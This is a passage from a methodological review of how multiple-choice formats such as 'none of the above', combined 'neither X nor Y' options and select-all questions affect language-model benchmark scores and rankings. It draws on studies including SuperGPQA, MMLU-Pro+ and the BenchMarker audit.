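In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) read the drop as evidence of memorization. They argue that a model that has learned to connect a question with the words of its answer will fail when those words disappear, while a model that understands the question can still rule out the other options. They replaced the correct answer in 13,346 MMLU questions and in 950 questions from a Spanish university entrance exam that has never been public. Models lost an average of 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exam.

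Bedi and colleagues interpret their medical results similarly, arguing that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning stays the same. But ruling out every other treatment can take more knowledge than recognizing the right one, so the reasoning doesn't always stay the same.

The private exam is the strongest evidence against the idea that the models had memorized the questions, because they can't have seen it in training and still lost half their score. Memorization might explain at most the extra 7 points on MMLU, but those could also come from differences in subjects and difficulty between the two exams.

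Sánchez Salido and colleagues also expected smaller drops on translated questions, which models are less likely to have seen, and they conclude that they found them. But their average drops were slightly larger on translated questions. On MMLU, the drop was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the entrance exam, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

Several models did worse than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on the English MMLU questions. A model that had lost access to a memorized answer and guessed would score about 25%, so a score of 9% means that GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased against the correct option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that "none of the others" is rarely correct. That is plausible, but such a bias would come from the question format rather than from memorizing the questions.

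The size of the drop is also a poor measure of reasoning ability, because a model that starts with a low score has less room to fall. On the same English questions, Llama-2-7B, a small and early model, started at 40% and lost 27.5% of its score, while GPT-4o lost 31%.

### Reluctance to reject every option

In *When All Options Are Wrong*, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) found similar failures on problems that models can solve without having memorized the question. They gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and no "none of the above" option. A model passed if it pointed out that neither answer was right, gave the correct sum itself or declined to choose. GPT-4o answered 82% of the sums correctly when the right answer was listed, but passed only 7% of the time when it wasn't. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 100% and 14%. Its pass rate rose to 88% when the prompt mentioned that the answer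 might not be listed, so most of its failures came from accepting the options it was given.

People also sometimes choose an answer when no option is correct. Góral and Wiśnios gave 50 people a quiz with 27 ordinary sums and three that had no correct option. On average, participants got 26.5 of the ordinary sums right and caught two of the three trick questions, though 14 people caught none. Missing the trick questions is not evidence that they had memorized the sums. Some may have noticed the error and followed the instruction to choose an option anyway.

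Training models to follow instructions can strengthen the habit of choosing a listed answer when none is correct. Qwen-Math-7B, a base model, passed 96.5% of the sums with no correct option, while the version trained to follow instructions passed only 8%. Góral and Wiśnios conclude that models should put critical thinking ahead of obedience. Their test can't fully separate poor critical thinking from obedience, because a model may pick a wrong sum to comply with what the user seems to want. That explanation is less plausible when the options include "something else", as they did when GPT-3.5 solved most of the arithmetic problems but still chose a wrong number.

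Models' reluctance to choose "none of the above" depends on the other options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) compared two kinds of option lists in which "none of the above" was the only correct choice. When the wrong options came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. When they were the question's own distractors, the figure was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 7% to 37% on a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. So these models often chose a believable wrong answer over "none of the above", but they did not avoid the phrase in general.

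This supports the earlier proposal that models pick whichever option seems least wrong. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), a study of six models that answer questions about videos, also supports it. Removing the correct answer hardly lowered the models' confidence in the option they chose, and they assigned almost no probability to "none of the above".

### Questions that the replacement spoils

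Sometimes the least wrong option is a reasonable answer. Tam and colleagues give the example of an MMLU question that asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the keyed answer is "a fetus". If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", a model may well choose "an embryo", the stage just before. The scorer would mark that choice wrong, even though someone who knows the subject could defend it because the boundary between the two stages is a matter of definition.

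Questions that ask for the best answer have the same problem. If the best treatment is removed from the list, the second best becomes the best available. This may be why 32 of the 100 questions in the medical study were not in the final set. Elhady and colleagues left such questions, about a fifth of MMLU, unchanged.

Researchers differ a lot in how strictly they screen questions before adding "none of the above". Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which questions could take the option, and it accepted 73% of questions in science and mathematics but only 50% in the social sciences. Even this screening was rough, since people agreed with GPT-4o on just 72% of a sample of 200 questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95% of MMLU, so their test probably contains many questions with a defensible wrong option.

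Kim and Jung started with 1,237 mathematics questions and removed 47 with errors in the answer key and 72 in which another option could still be correct. One of the 72 asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, with "1:04" as the key and "15:60" as another option. On reliably solved questions, the cleanup lowered the rate of wrong choices from 13.0% to 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and from 15.7% to 12.8% for GPT-5 mini. Faulty questions therefore accounted for roughly a fifth to a third of the apparent failures. The share could be larger in subjects such as business ethics, where more answers are open to debate.

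### When the extra option attracts models

Models do sometimes choose an option that lets them avoid committing to an answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and one of those two answers was always correct. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average.

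The wording of the extra option hardly mattered. Models chose "Cerulean" or "Triangular" almost as often as "Unknown", and one model described "Cerulean" in its response as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the same questions again, the models answered about 66% of them correctly. The researchers conclude that the models could have answered and that the option itself made them abstain.

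That conclusion is too strong for many of the questions. With two options, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so correcting the 66% for guessing gives (0.66 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.32. This is what we would expect if the models knew the answer to about a third of these questions and guessed the rest. The two-option version also hints that the facts settle the matter, while a third option suggests that they may not. Some, but not all, of the abstention was probably a sensible response to uncertainty.

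On ordinary four-option questions, adding "Unknown" had little effect. Models chose it between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time, even on LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions that they often got wrong. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why models chose it so often on the true-false problems. They may choose it more often when the only alternatives are "true" and "false" than when the list contains a specific answer that looks plausible.

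## Do models fail at combined options when they know each part?

Some models do, most clearly when an option has the form "neither X nor Y". A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 14 out of 100 on such questions when it chose between whole options, but 77 when it judged each part separately and a program combined the judgments. This method barely improved its score on options of the form "X and Y". Low scores on select-all questions and on options such as "both X and Y are correct" are weaker evidence, because strict scoring or an unstated convention can also produce them.

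### Two answers in every option

Junias and Pacheco (2026) built the benchmark *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* from CommonsenseQA, an older set of everyday questions. For each of 4,999 questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote and filtered possible answers until three correct and four incorrect ones remained. A program then joined the answers in pairs with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR. Each finished question has four of these pairs as options, and exactly one is valid. All four options use the same connecting word, except in a quarter of the questions, called MIXED, where the words can differ.

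One example question is what you would use to write on a whiteboard. A marker and a dry-erase pen both work, but chalk doesn't. Adding an eraser, which also doesn't work, gives the following pairs.

| Pair | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, dry-erase pen | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Marker, chalk | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Chalk, eraser | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |

In a NEITHER/NOR question, the correct option pairs two bad answers, and every distractor contains at least one good answer. Someone who knows which of the four objects can write on a whiteboard has all the facts needed to answer any version of the question.

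Junias and Pacheco report macro-F1, which looks at each answer letter separately. Suppose A is the key in 25 of 100 questions, and a model answers A 50 times, 20 of them correctly. Its precision for A is 20/50 = 0.4 and its recall is 20/25 = 0.8. Its F1 score for A is

2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53

and macro-F1 is the average over the four letters, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that favors one letter gets a lower macro-F1, but in these experiments the figure is usually within about a point of plain accuracy.

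The models in the next table had to answer with a single letter and saw no worked examples.

| Model | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | MIXED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.5 | 70.1 | 39.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1 | 76.7 | 23.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 70.9 | 13.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.6 | 68.9 | 12.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 41.8 |

Guessing would score about 25, so the Llama and Qwen models did worse than chance on NEITHER/NOR. They often picked an option because its parts were good answers to the question. Asked where to buy a glass of wine, Llama 3.1 8B chose "NEITHER licensed restaurant NOR home kitchen", which rules out the most obvious place. The correct answer was "NEITHER public park NOR home kitchen". This is similar to the mistake made by the base models that answered "frog" when completing a sentence about animals that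 are not amphibians.

The questions may be part of the problem. "Neither a public park nor a home kitchen" is a strange reply to someone who asks where to buy wine, and the prompt didn't explain when such an option counts as correct. But when the prompt included three solved examples, which should have made the rule clear, the score of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 13.4 to 10.7. People did better, getting seven out of ten questions right for NEITHER/NOR, seven for OR and nine each for AND and MIXED, though ten questions per type are too few for a precise comparison.

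Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. When people checked half of the test questions, they upheld 96.4% of the OR keys and 89.2% of the AND keys, but only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR keys. A NEITHER/NOR key is right only if both answers are clearly bad, and GPT-4o-mini was prompted to write bad answers that were nearly good.

After training on about 12,000 of these questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored around 90 on NEITHER/NOR, and Junias and Pacheco conclude that models can learn the task. But it scored 93.2 on the half that nobody had checked, far above the share of answer keys that people accepted in the other half. The training may have taught the model to recognize GPT-4o-mini's nearly good answers as well as the logic of "neither".

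### Judging each part alone

In August 2026, the same researchers tested whether models had the knowledge these questions require. In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026), a program splits each combined option into its two answers and their connecting word, so the model never sees the combination. For each distinct answer, the model sees the question and two statements, (A) that the answer fits and (B) that it doesn't. The program compares the model's probabilities for the letters A and B to produce a score between 0 and 1. This took 5.6 requests per question on average, because the model judges each answer only once, even if it appears in several options.

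The program then labels every answer true or false, choosing the labels that agree best with the model's scores while leaving exactly one option valid. Suppose a model gives the marker 0.95, the dry-erase pen 0.90, chalk 0.60 and the eraser 0.05. If everything above 0.5 counted as true, "a marker AND a dry-erase pen" and "a marker AND chalk" would both be valid. Relabeling chalk as false loses 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 points of agreement, while relabeling the dry-erase pen loses 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The program therefore labels chalk false and selects the right option, "a marker AND a dry-erase pen", even though the model was wrong about chalk.

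The next table compares this method with the direct prompt that gave Llama 3.1 8B its best overall score. With that prompt, the model reasoned in writing before choosing an answer.

| Questions | Whole options | Parts judged alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| OR | 62.3 | 84.0 |
| NEITHER/NOR | 13.9 | 76.8 |
| MIXED | 46.1 | 75.2 |
| All | 48.3 | 77.0 |

Most of the gain came from separating the judgments. When Junias and Pacheco applied the logical rules to each option on its own and used the scores only to break ties, the model reached 72.1. Adding the rule that exactly one option is valid raised this to 75.8, and adjusting the scores using training questions raised it to 77.0.

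The researchers repeated the experiment on a second benchmark, LOGICAL-SATA, which has 5,400 questions about passages. The table compares each model's best result from any direct prompt with its result when it judged the parts alone, without the final adjustment.

| Model | All, whole options | All, parts alone | NEITHER/NOR, whole options | NEITHER/NOR, parts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.8 | 52.2 | 17.2 | 49.6 |
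| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.5 | 72.5 | 12.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.6 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 71.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 44.5 | 79.8 | 17.4 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9 | 81.4 | 28.9 | 80.6 |

On AND questions, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 86.3 with whole options and 82.6 with split ones. It seems to have had no trouble with "and", so splitting the options only removed context.

One of the researchers and another person each answered 40 LOGICAL-SATA questions. They matched the answer key on 87.5% and 80.0% of the questions and agreed with each other on 75.0%, or 0.67 after correcting for guessing. Scores around 80% are therefore close to what people achieve, and some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the key.

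### How much did the models know?

On LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, Llama 3.1 8B judged 83% of the single answers correctly. That is high for one answer but not for a whole question. If its errors were independent, it would judge all 5.6 answers in an average question correctly only

0.83^5.6 ≈ 0.35

of the time. So it knew every part of roughly a third of the questions, and the program often reached the right option despite a wrong judgment somewhere.

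Even this low estimate implies that the model failed to combine facts it knew on NEITHER/NOR questions. If it had correctly answered the roughly one third of questions for which it knew every part, it would have scored at least 35%, plus any correct guesses on the rest. It scored 14%, so it must have missed more than half of the questions for which it had all the facts. AND questions show no such gap, because the model's score on whole options was about as high as its knowledge of the parts would allow.

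In a more direct test from the first paper, Junias and Pacheco told Llama 3.1 8B which answers were right and asked whether a pair of answers satisfied the word connecting them. Missing knowledge can't cause errors here, yet the model was correct only 69% of the time for AND, 59% for NEITHER/NOR and 52% for OR. The OR result is hardly better than guessing, which is puzzling because the model did better on full OR questions with four options. The phrasing of this test may therefore have caused some of the errors.

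How well a model appears to know the parts also depends on how the evaluator measures its confidence. When Llama 3.1 8B stated its confidence in each answer as a number from 0 to 10, the combined score was 53.5, only 5 points above the direct result, compared with 75.8 when the evaluator used letter probabilities. The large gap that Junias and Pacheco found is therefore between the judgments an evaluator can extract from the model's probabilities and the choices the model makes. This resembles the earlier finding that models' internal states still separated right answers from wrong ones after their verdicts on negated questions had become unreliable.

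Written reasoning helped surprisingly little, although it should make combining the parts easier. On NEITHER/NOR questions from LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 12.1 to 13.9 and Llama 3.3 70B from 17.1 to 23.2. All five models in the August experiment are older open models without training in long reasoning, so the result may not hold for newer ones. The questions are also artificial, with exactly two parts per option.

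### Select-all questions

Select-all questions have no connecting words. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on about 1,600 such questions, which also supply the answers in LOGICAL-SATA. The questions are about passages from news, law, biomedicine and other fields. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right set of options on 41.8% of questions. Yet 87.5% of the options it chose were correct, and it found 81.2% of the correct ones.

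A model could score 41.8% without failing to combine its judgments of individual options. Most of the questions have between 6 and 15 options. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right on 0.92^10 ≈ 43% of questions.

Nearly all the models tended to choose too few options. Llama 3.1 70B left out about one correct option per question on average. Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on three models, whose scores averaged 33.0% with the standard prompt.

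| Change | Whole set correct |
|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| Tell the model to check each option in turn | 30.5% |
| Show solved examples | 28.4% |
| Tell the model how many options are correct | 54.0% |
| Ask a separate single-answer question for each correct option | 45.5% |

In the last row, the model got credit only if it answered all the separate questions correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that models can often recognize the correct answers but fail to determine how many there are.

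That is part of the explanation, but both successful changes also make the task easier. Telling the model that three of ten options are correct leaves 120 possible sets instead of about a thousand. A single-answer question removes the other correct options, so the model only has to find the one that fits best. With either change, the model no longer has to decide how well an option must fit to count as correct, which is the difficulty NBME describes for true-false questions. People without expert knowledge also found this hard, getting the whole set right only 17.9% of the time.

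Asking about each option separately raised the score of Phi-3 7B from 3.0% to 25.5%, but a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.9% to 0.1% because it answered yes to far too many options. Xu and colleagues got better results with a method called Choice Funnel. The model picks the most likely option, a program removes it from the list, and the model picks again until it chooses "none of the above" or meets a stopping threshold. With this method, Phi-3 7B scored 29.3% and the DeepSeek model scored 14.4%.

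### "Both X and Y are correct"

Some benchmarks add a single combined option, such as "Both X and Y are correct", to an ordinary list of answers. *MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024) does this for about two thirds of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In 3,718 questions the combined option is correct, joining the original answer to a second correct one written by GPT-4o. In another 2,124 it joins the right answer to a wrong one, and in 2,029 it joins two wrong ones.

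All six models scored lower than they did on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o lost 14.3 points on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 8.5. The paper lists o1-preview's average loss as 7.5 points, the smallest of the six, but this must be a mistake because the model lost more than that in every subject. Without computer science, where the printed loss also looks wrong, its average loss was about 13 points.

The models did worst when both answers were correct. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues see this as a sign that models stick to one answer and fail to weigh the others. Their own example suggests a simpler reason, which is that the models chose a correct answer that was scored as wrong. The question asks, "What number multiplied by 4 equals 36?", and the options include 9, 36/4 and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". Four of the six models chose 9, and the scorer marked them wrong.

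Those models had solved the problem. The fraction 36/4 equals 9, which is also a separate option, so a test taker who chooses 9 loses the mark for not following the convention that "both" beats a single correct answer. Other mathematical questions were built the same way, because the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write the second answer by putting numbers or equations in another form. GPT-4o's own score then fell by 26 points in mathematics but only 3 in law.

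The false pairs are more informative, because a model that picks one has chosen at least one wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose about ten true pairs for every false pair, and Llama 3.1 405B chose about three. The convention alone can't explain that difference, though it may reflect knowledge as much as skill at combining answers.

### Combination questions from real exams

The exam questions closest to the "I and II only" format come from Poland. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models on official exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. One question lists three statements about chemotherapy and offers the options "1,2", "all of the above", "1,3", "2 only" and "3 only". The overlap between the options reveals part of the answer, as in the hockey-puck question.

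Lasik and colleagues deleted the options and asked the models to list the true statements. A model received credit only if its list was complete and correct. The results below are for the English version of the final exam for medical graduates.

| Model | Original combination question | List of true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 83.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 81.8% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 48.6% |
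| Gemma 3 12B | 63.0% | 41.3% |
| Meditron3 70B | 50.6% | 45.6% |

Here the combined options raised the scores. This is consistent with the August experiment because the two studies removed different things. Junias and Pacheco had their program do the combining instead of the model, but the program could still use the list of options. Lasik and colleagues removed the list, which also removed the clues in it and the chance to guess among five options. The idealized test taker from the earlier calculations also did worse without the list.

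Part of the drop is not due to gaps in medical knowledge. On the Polish version of the exam, Gemma 3 12B answered 57.7% of the combination questions correctly with the options, but produced the right list for only 2.6% without them. Removing the options didn't change what the model knew. The software allowed it to output little more than statement numbers, so it probably failed to give its answer in the required form.

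Averaged over the seven sets of Polish exams, Qwen3.5 122B scored about 6 points lower on combination questions than on a group of single-answer questions, and Llama 3.3 70B had nearly the same gap. The students in Michigan had a similar gap, so strong models don't seem to find the format much harder than people do. As in Michigan, the two kinds of question cover different material, which may explain part of the gap.

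These models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Few tests of this kind have included newer models that do reason. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) used 96 questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, with 32 each of single-answer, select-all and true-false. The models averaged 94% on the single-answer questions and did worse on the other two types. Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest on all three types and got every single-answer question right when it reasoned first. The study can't show how large the effect of the format is, because it has few questions of each type and their content differs between types. The Zurich law exams can't show this either, because they mix combination with negation. No experiment here asks one of the strongest models of late 2026 to judge the parts and then the whole of the same question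 with time to reason.

### When combining is part of the skill

A model that knows each part of a combined option but gets the option wrong has failed to combine the parts. Whether that failure should lower its score depends on what the test is for. In a test of medical knowledge, the score on a question about two drugs shouldn't depend on how the options combine them. But a treatment guideline may say that a patient should receive neither drug, and a model that reads this as a recommendation is dangerous however well it knows each drug. A test of whether models follow such guidelines should use the score on whole options.

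The higher score is also partly due to the program in the August experiment, which applies the logic perfectly and, given correct judgments, would answer every question correctly. Llama 3.1 8B scores 77 on NEITHER/NOR questions with this program, but 14 when a user asks it the same questions directly.

A separate failure to combine is harder to show when options contain more statements. Some established benchmarks have two-part options, such as MMLU's questions that pair two moral judgments. But many exam questions have three or more statements, and *SuperGPQA* (2025) includes instructions for question writers to combine numbered statements in the same way. A test taker who judges each statement with 83% accuracy and makes independent errors will get both of two statements right 69% of the time, but all of five statements right only 39% of the time. Ordinary gaps in knowledge may therefore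 be enough to explain a low score on a five-statement question.

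## How common are such questions in benchmarks, and do they change model rankings?

Most well-known English benchmarks contain few questions in these formats, but MMLU contains many. An automated audit of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions found that about 12% had combined options, 6% had negated stems, 4% offered "all of the above" and 3% offered "none of the above". It also found that removing badly written questions can change the ranking of models with similar scores. But the audit counted 19 kinds of bad writing together, and these four formats made up only a small part of the total.

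### How the questions get into benchmarks

Many benchmark questions come straight from exams, in whatever format the examiners used. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. Several of the papers that drew on human exams assumed the questions were good.

Questions also pass from one benchmark to another. *SuperGPQA* includes questions from 15 existing sets, among them medical and legal sets and MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. An exam question in MMLU could therefore reach SuperGPQA with its format unchanged.

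Other researchers add these formats to make an old benchmark harder, as Elhady and colleagues did with "none of the above" and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did with "both X and Y are correct". SuperGPQA used combination questions partly because it needed many wrong options, which were hard to produce.

### How SuperGPQA's writers combine statements

SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions on 285 graduate-level subjects, with an average of 9.67 options each. Experts chose the sources, and students at leading Chinese universities turned the material into multiple-choice questions. Language models suggested extra distractors, which the students checked.

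This process worked badly for questions that ask which statement is correct or incorrect. The prompt told the models to write a plausible but wrong option. Negated questions save human writers work, as Chiavaroli observed, but their distractors must be true statements, so adding a false one creates a second right answer. One rejected question asks which of ten descriptions of the function of gut movement is incorrect. The key is "Breaking down large food molecules into smaller molecules", but the reviewers noted that several other options are also incorrect, including one about maintaining the pH balance in the stomach.

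The developers therefore required writers to put such questions into a standard form. The main points of their instructions for combining statements are:

1. Collect statements about several related concepts from textbooks and existing multiple-choice questions.
2. Adapt them so that some are true and some are false, and make the false ones hard to dismiss.
3. Number the statements in an order that gives nothing away, for instance by not always putting the true ones first.
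4. Write a stem that asks which statements are correct, or which are incorrect.
5. Build options such as "I and II" or "II and III", and make sure that exactly one is right.

This largely solves the problem of finding distractors, because once the writer knows which statements are true, every other combination is wrong. Four statements can form 15 different sets, more than enough for ten options. The instructions also give a second purpose, to test several pieces of knowledge at once.

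One of SuperGPQA's sample questions has four statements about dance, of which the third and fourth are true, and ten combinations to choose from. The idealized test taker from the earlier calculations, who knows each statement with probability 0.7, would have an expected score of 0.66, compared with 0.80 on a plain question with ten options and 0.52 if she had to select the true statements without a list of combinations. Even a list of ten options reveals some information. No option combines the two true statements with just one of the false ones, so anyone who knows that statements 3 and 4 are true and statement 1 is false can infer that statement 2 is also false.

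SuperGPQA labels this question "easy", but its wording is difficult for reasons unrelated to the format. The fourth statement is that Korean court dance "does not belong to secondary civilization", a phrase few readers will understand. To answer correctly, the test taker must also accept this negated statement as true.

Language models then screened the finished questions, with one prompt for rejecting negated stems and options such as "all of the above", and another for rejecting options that refer to each other. These checks conflict with the writing instructions, which allow questions about which statements are incorrect. Experts reviewed suspicious questions and could revise them, so a question that failed a check could still end up in the benchmark.

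Balepur and colleagues' audit suggests that between 5% and 9% of SuperGPQA's questions, or roughly 1,400 to 2,500, have combined options. Some may already have had them in the original exams.

### How the audit judged questions

Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker to detect questions that appear online, options that give away the answer through superficial clues, and bad writing. To check the writing, they used 19 rules from Tarrant and colleagues' 2006 study of nursing exams. Four of the rules forbid combined options, negated stems, "all of the above" and "none of the above". The other 15 cover faults such as unclear language, implausible distractors, more than one right answer and numbers out of order. Tarrant and colleagues considered a question unacceptable if it broke two or more rules.

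A language model checks questions against each rule separately. Its prompt contains a definition of the rule, three questions that break it and three that don't, and an instruction to pass borderline cases. Balepur and colleagues picked the judge for each rule by testing 23 models against human labels. They chose Google's Gemini models for 12 rules, GPT-5 for four and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for three.

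To get these labels, one graduate researcher marked benchmark questions for each rule, and a second marked 50 of them again. The two agreed at least 85% of the time on every rule. The researchers also used existing labels from university exams.

| Labels | Gemini 2.5 Pro agrees | Always answering "no flaw" | Cohen's kappa for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (3,419 labels) | 81.5% | 74.4% | 0.53 |
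| University exams (4,123 labels) | 85.9% | 92.5% | 0.33 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the university exams, a judge that never found a flaw would have agreed with people more often than Gemini did, because people found a flaw in only 7.5% of cases. Gemini still did better than chance, but it reported many flaws that people did not.

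These figures average over all 19 rules. Judges probably do better on the four formats, since "none of the above" is easier to spot than vague language. For example, the open model Command R agreed with people most on simple matters, such as whether a certain option was present or numbers were in order, and less on matters of opinion, such as whether a stem contained unnecessary text.

Even a good judge can overstate how common a rare format is. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions are negated, and a judge finds all 30 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 970. It will report about 49 negated questions, or 4.9% instead of 3%.

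### How common each format is

The audit covered up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 English benchmarks. Four come from student exams: MMLU, ARC (school science), AQuA (algebra) and a set of math questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Crowdworkers, researchers or language models wrote most of the other eight, which include SuperGPQA.

| Format | Four exam-based benchmarks | Eight other benchmarks | MMLU alone |
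|---|---|---|---|
| Combined options | 5.6% | 2.9% | 11.7% |
| Negated stem | 4.3% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| "All of the above" | 2.0% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| "None of the above" | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

All four formats are more common on average in the exam-based group, but their frequency varies widely between benchmarks. Only 0.7% of ARC's questions have combined options. AQuA has the highest share of "none of the above" questions, at 11.8%, though the sample contained only 127 of its questions.

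MMLU's 11.7% also covers more than the "I and II only" type. It probably includes MMLU's questions about pairs of moral judgments, whose options run from "Wrong, Wrong" to "Not wrong, Not wrong", because the judges' example of a combined option is a list of this form. The four options cover every possible pair of judgments, so they give no clues to the answer, unlike the combinations in most exam questions.

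The audit doesn't show how common these formats are in other languages or in specialist exams. The Korean exams collected by Son and colleagues had a far higher share of negated questions, and the medical and law exams from Poland and Zurich contain many combination questions. Evaluators who use such a benchmark should count its formats rather than rely on the MMLU figures.

### Do badly written questions lower scores?

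Balepur and colleagues tested ten models on all 12 benchmarks. The models correctly answered 75% of the questions that broke two or more rules, compared with 83% of the rest. The gap appears within each of the 11 benchmarks that allow a comparison, so it isn't just due to some benchmarks being both harder and worse written. Accuracy was 86% against 89% in ARC, 77% against 83% in MMLU and 45% against 57% in SuperGPQA. The twelfth benchmark, HellaSwag, had no question that broke fewer than two rules.

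We can infer very little about the four formats from this result, because they account for about 8% of all rule violations in the exam-based benchmarks and 1% in the others, by the sum of the audit's rates for each rule. The most common faults in the exam-based group were unnecessary text (36% of questions) and unfocused stems (25%). In the other group, 61% of questions had a stem that didn't fully state the problem, 56% had implausible distractors and 54% had unclear language.

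The two-rule threshold weakens the link further, because a negated question with no other fault breaks only one rule and is grouped with the better-written questions. Even if negation alone lowered models' scores by ten points, this comparison might not show it at all.

Badly written questions may also be harder for other reasons. The judge found more than one defensible answer in 39% of SuperGPQA's questions, and a model can lose marks on those without making a mistake. Some of these faults come from attempts to make benchmarks harder. In MMLU-Pro, language models wrote additional distractors, and the ten models averaged 63%, compared with 79% on MMLU. But 22% of MMLU-Pro's questions had more than one right answer, compared with 10% of MMLU's. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the key is "zero" and "does not change" is a distractor. Questions that break several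 rules may also cover harder material, and the audit didn't compare them with corrected versions.

### Do they change rankings?

Balepur and colleagues ranked the ten models on all the questions, then again without the questions that broke two or more rules. For comparison, they averaged the models' scores over 100 random sets of questions, each the same size as the remaining set. The table shows the six models that changed places, with their ranks in brackets. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

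| Model | All questions | Random sets | Better-written questions | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 91.6% (1) | 95.8% (2) | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.4% (2) | 90.8% (3) | 93.7% (4) | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 90.9% (2) | 96.1% (1) | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.8% (4) | 89.9% (4) | 95.3% (3) | 5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% (5) | 87.2% (5) | 91.9% (6) | 4.7 |
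| GPT-5 nano | 82.5% (6) | 86.8% (6) | 92.7% (5) | 5.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rose two places and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell two. In statistical tests, these changes were larger than random removal would produce. By contrast, removing questions that appear online, or questions whose options give away the answer, left all ten ranks unchanged.

Part of the two-place movement, however, also appears on the random sets, where Gemini and Sonnet swap places, so it is not due to how the questions are written. Compared with the random sets, no model moves more than one place. The random sets seem to have the same mix of benchmarks as the better-written set, which draws more heavily on exam-based benchmarks than the full set does. If they had the full set's mix, these models' average scores would be almost the same as on the full set, but the scores are about four points higher.

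The choice of judges could also have influenced the result. A model that misunderstands a question may be more likely to judge it unclear, so the remaining questions may favor the models that did the judging. Gemini models and GPT-5 judged 16 of the 19 rules. The three models that rose were Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller versions of GPT-5, while both Claude models fell. But GPT-5 also fell one place, and the pattern could have arisen by chance.

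### Why an equal cost leaves the ranking alone

A format can reverse the order of two models only if it lowers one model's score more than the other's. The rarer the format, the larger this difference must be. In the invented example below, 12% of a benchmark's questions are combination questions, about the same share as in MMLU. Model A scores 80% on the plain questions and Model B scores 78%. If the format had no effect, each model would score the same on the combination questions as on the plain ones.

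| Cost of the format | A on combination questions | B on combination questions | A overall | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 78% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| 20 points for both | 60% | 58% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| 30 points for A, 5 for B | 50% | 73% | 76.4% | 77.4% |

In the second row, both models lose 2.4 points overall and A stays two points ahead. In the third, A loses 3.6 points and B only 0.6, so B takes the lead although it knows less. In general, the order reverses when

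share of questions in the format × difference in cost > lead on plain questions

Here the left side is 0.12 × 25 = 3 points, which is more than A's lead of two.

The same rule gives a rough limit on how much these formats can affect results on real benchmarks. To overturn a two-point lead on MMLU, the combination format would have to lower one model's accuracy on those questions by about 17 points more than the other's. In the eight benchmarks that don't come from exams, the difference would have to be about 69 points. If half of a benchmark's questions were negated, a difference of just over four points would be enough.

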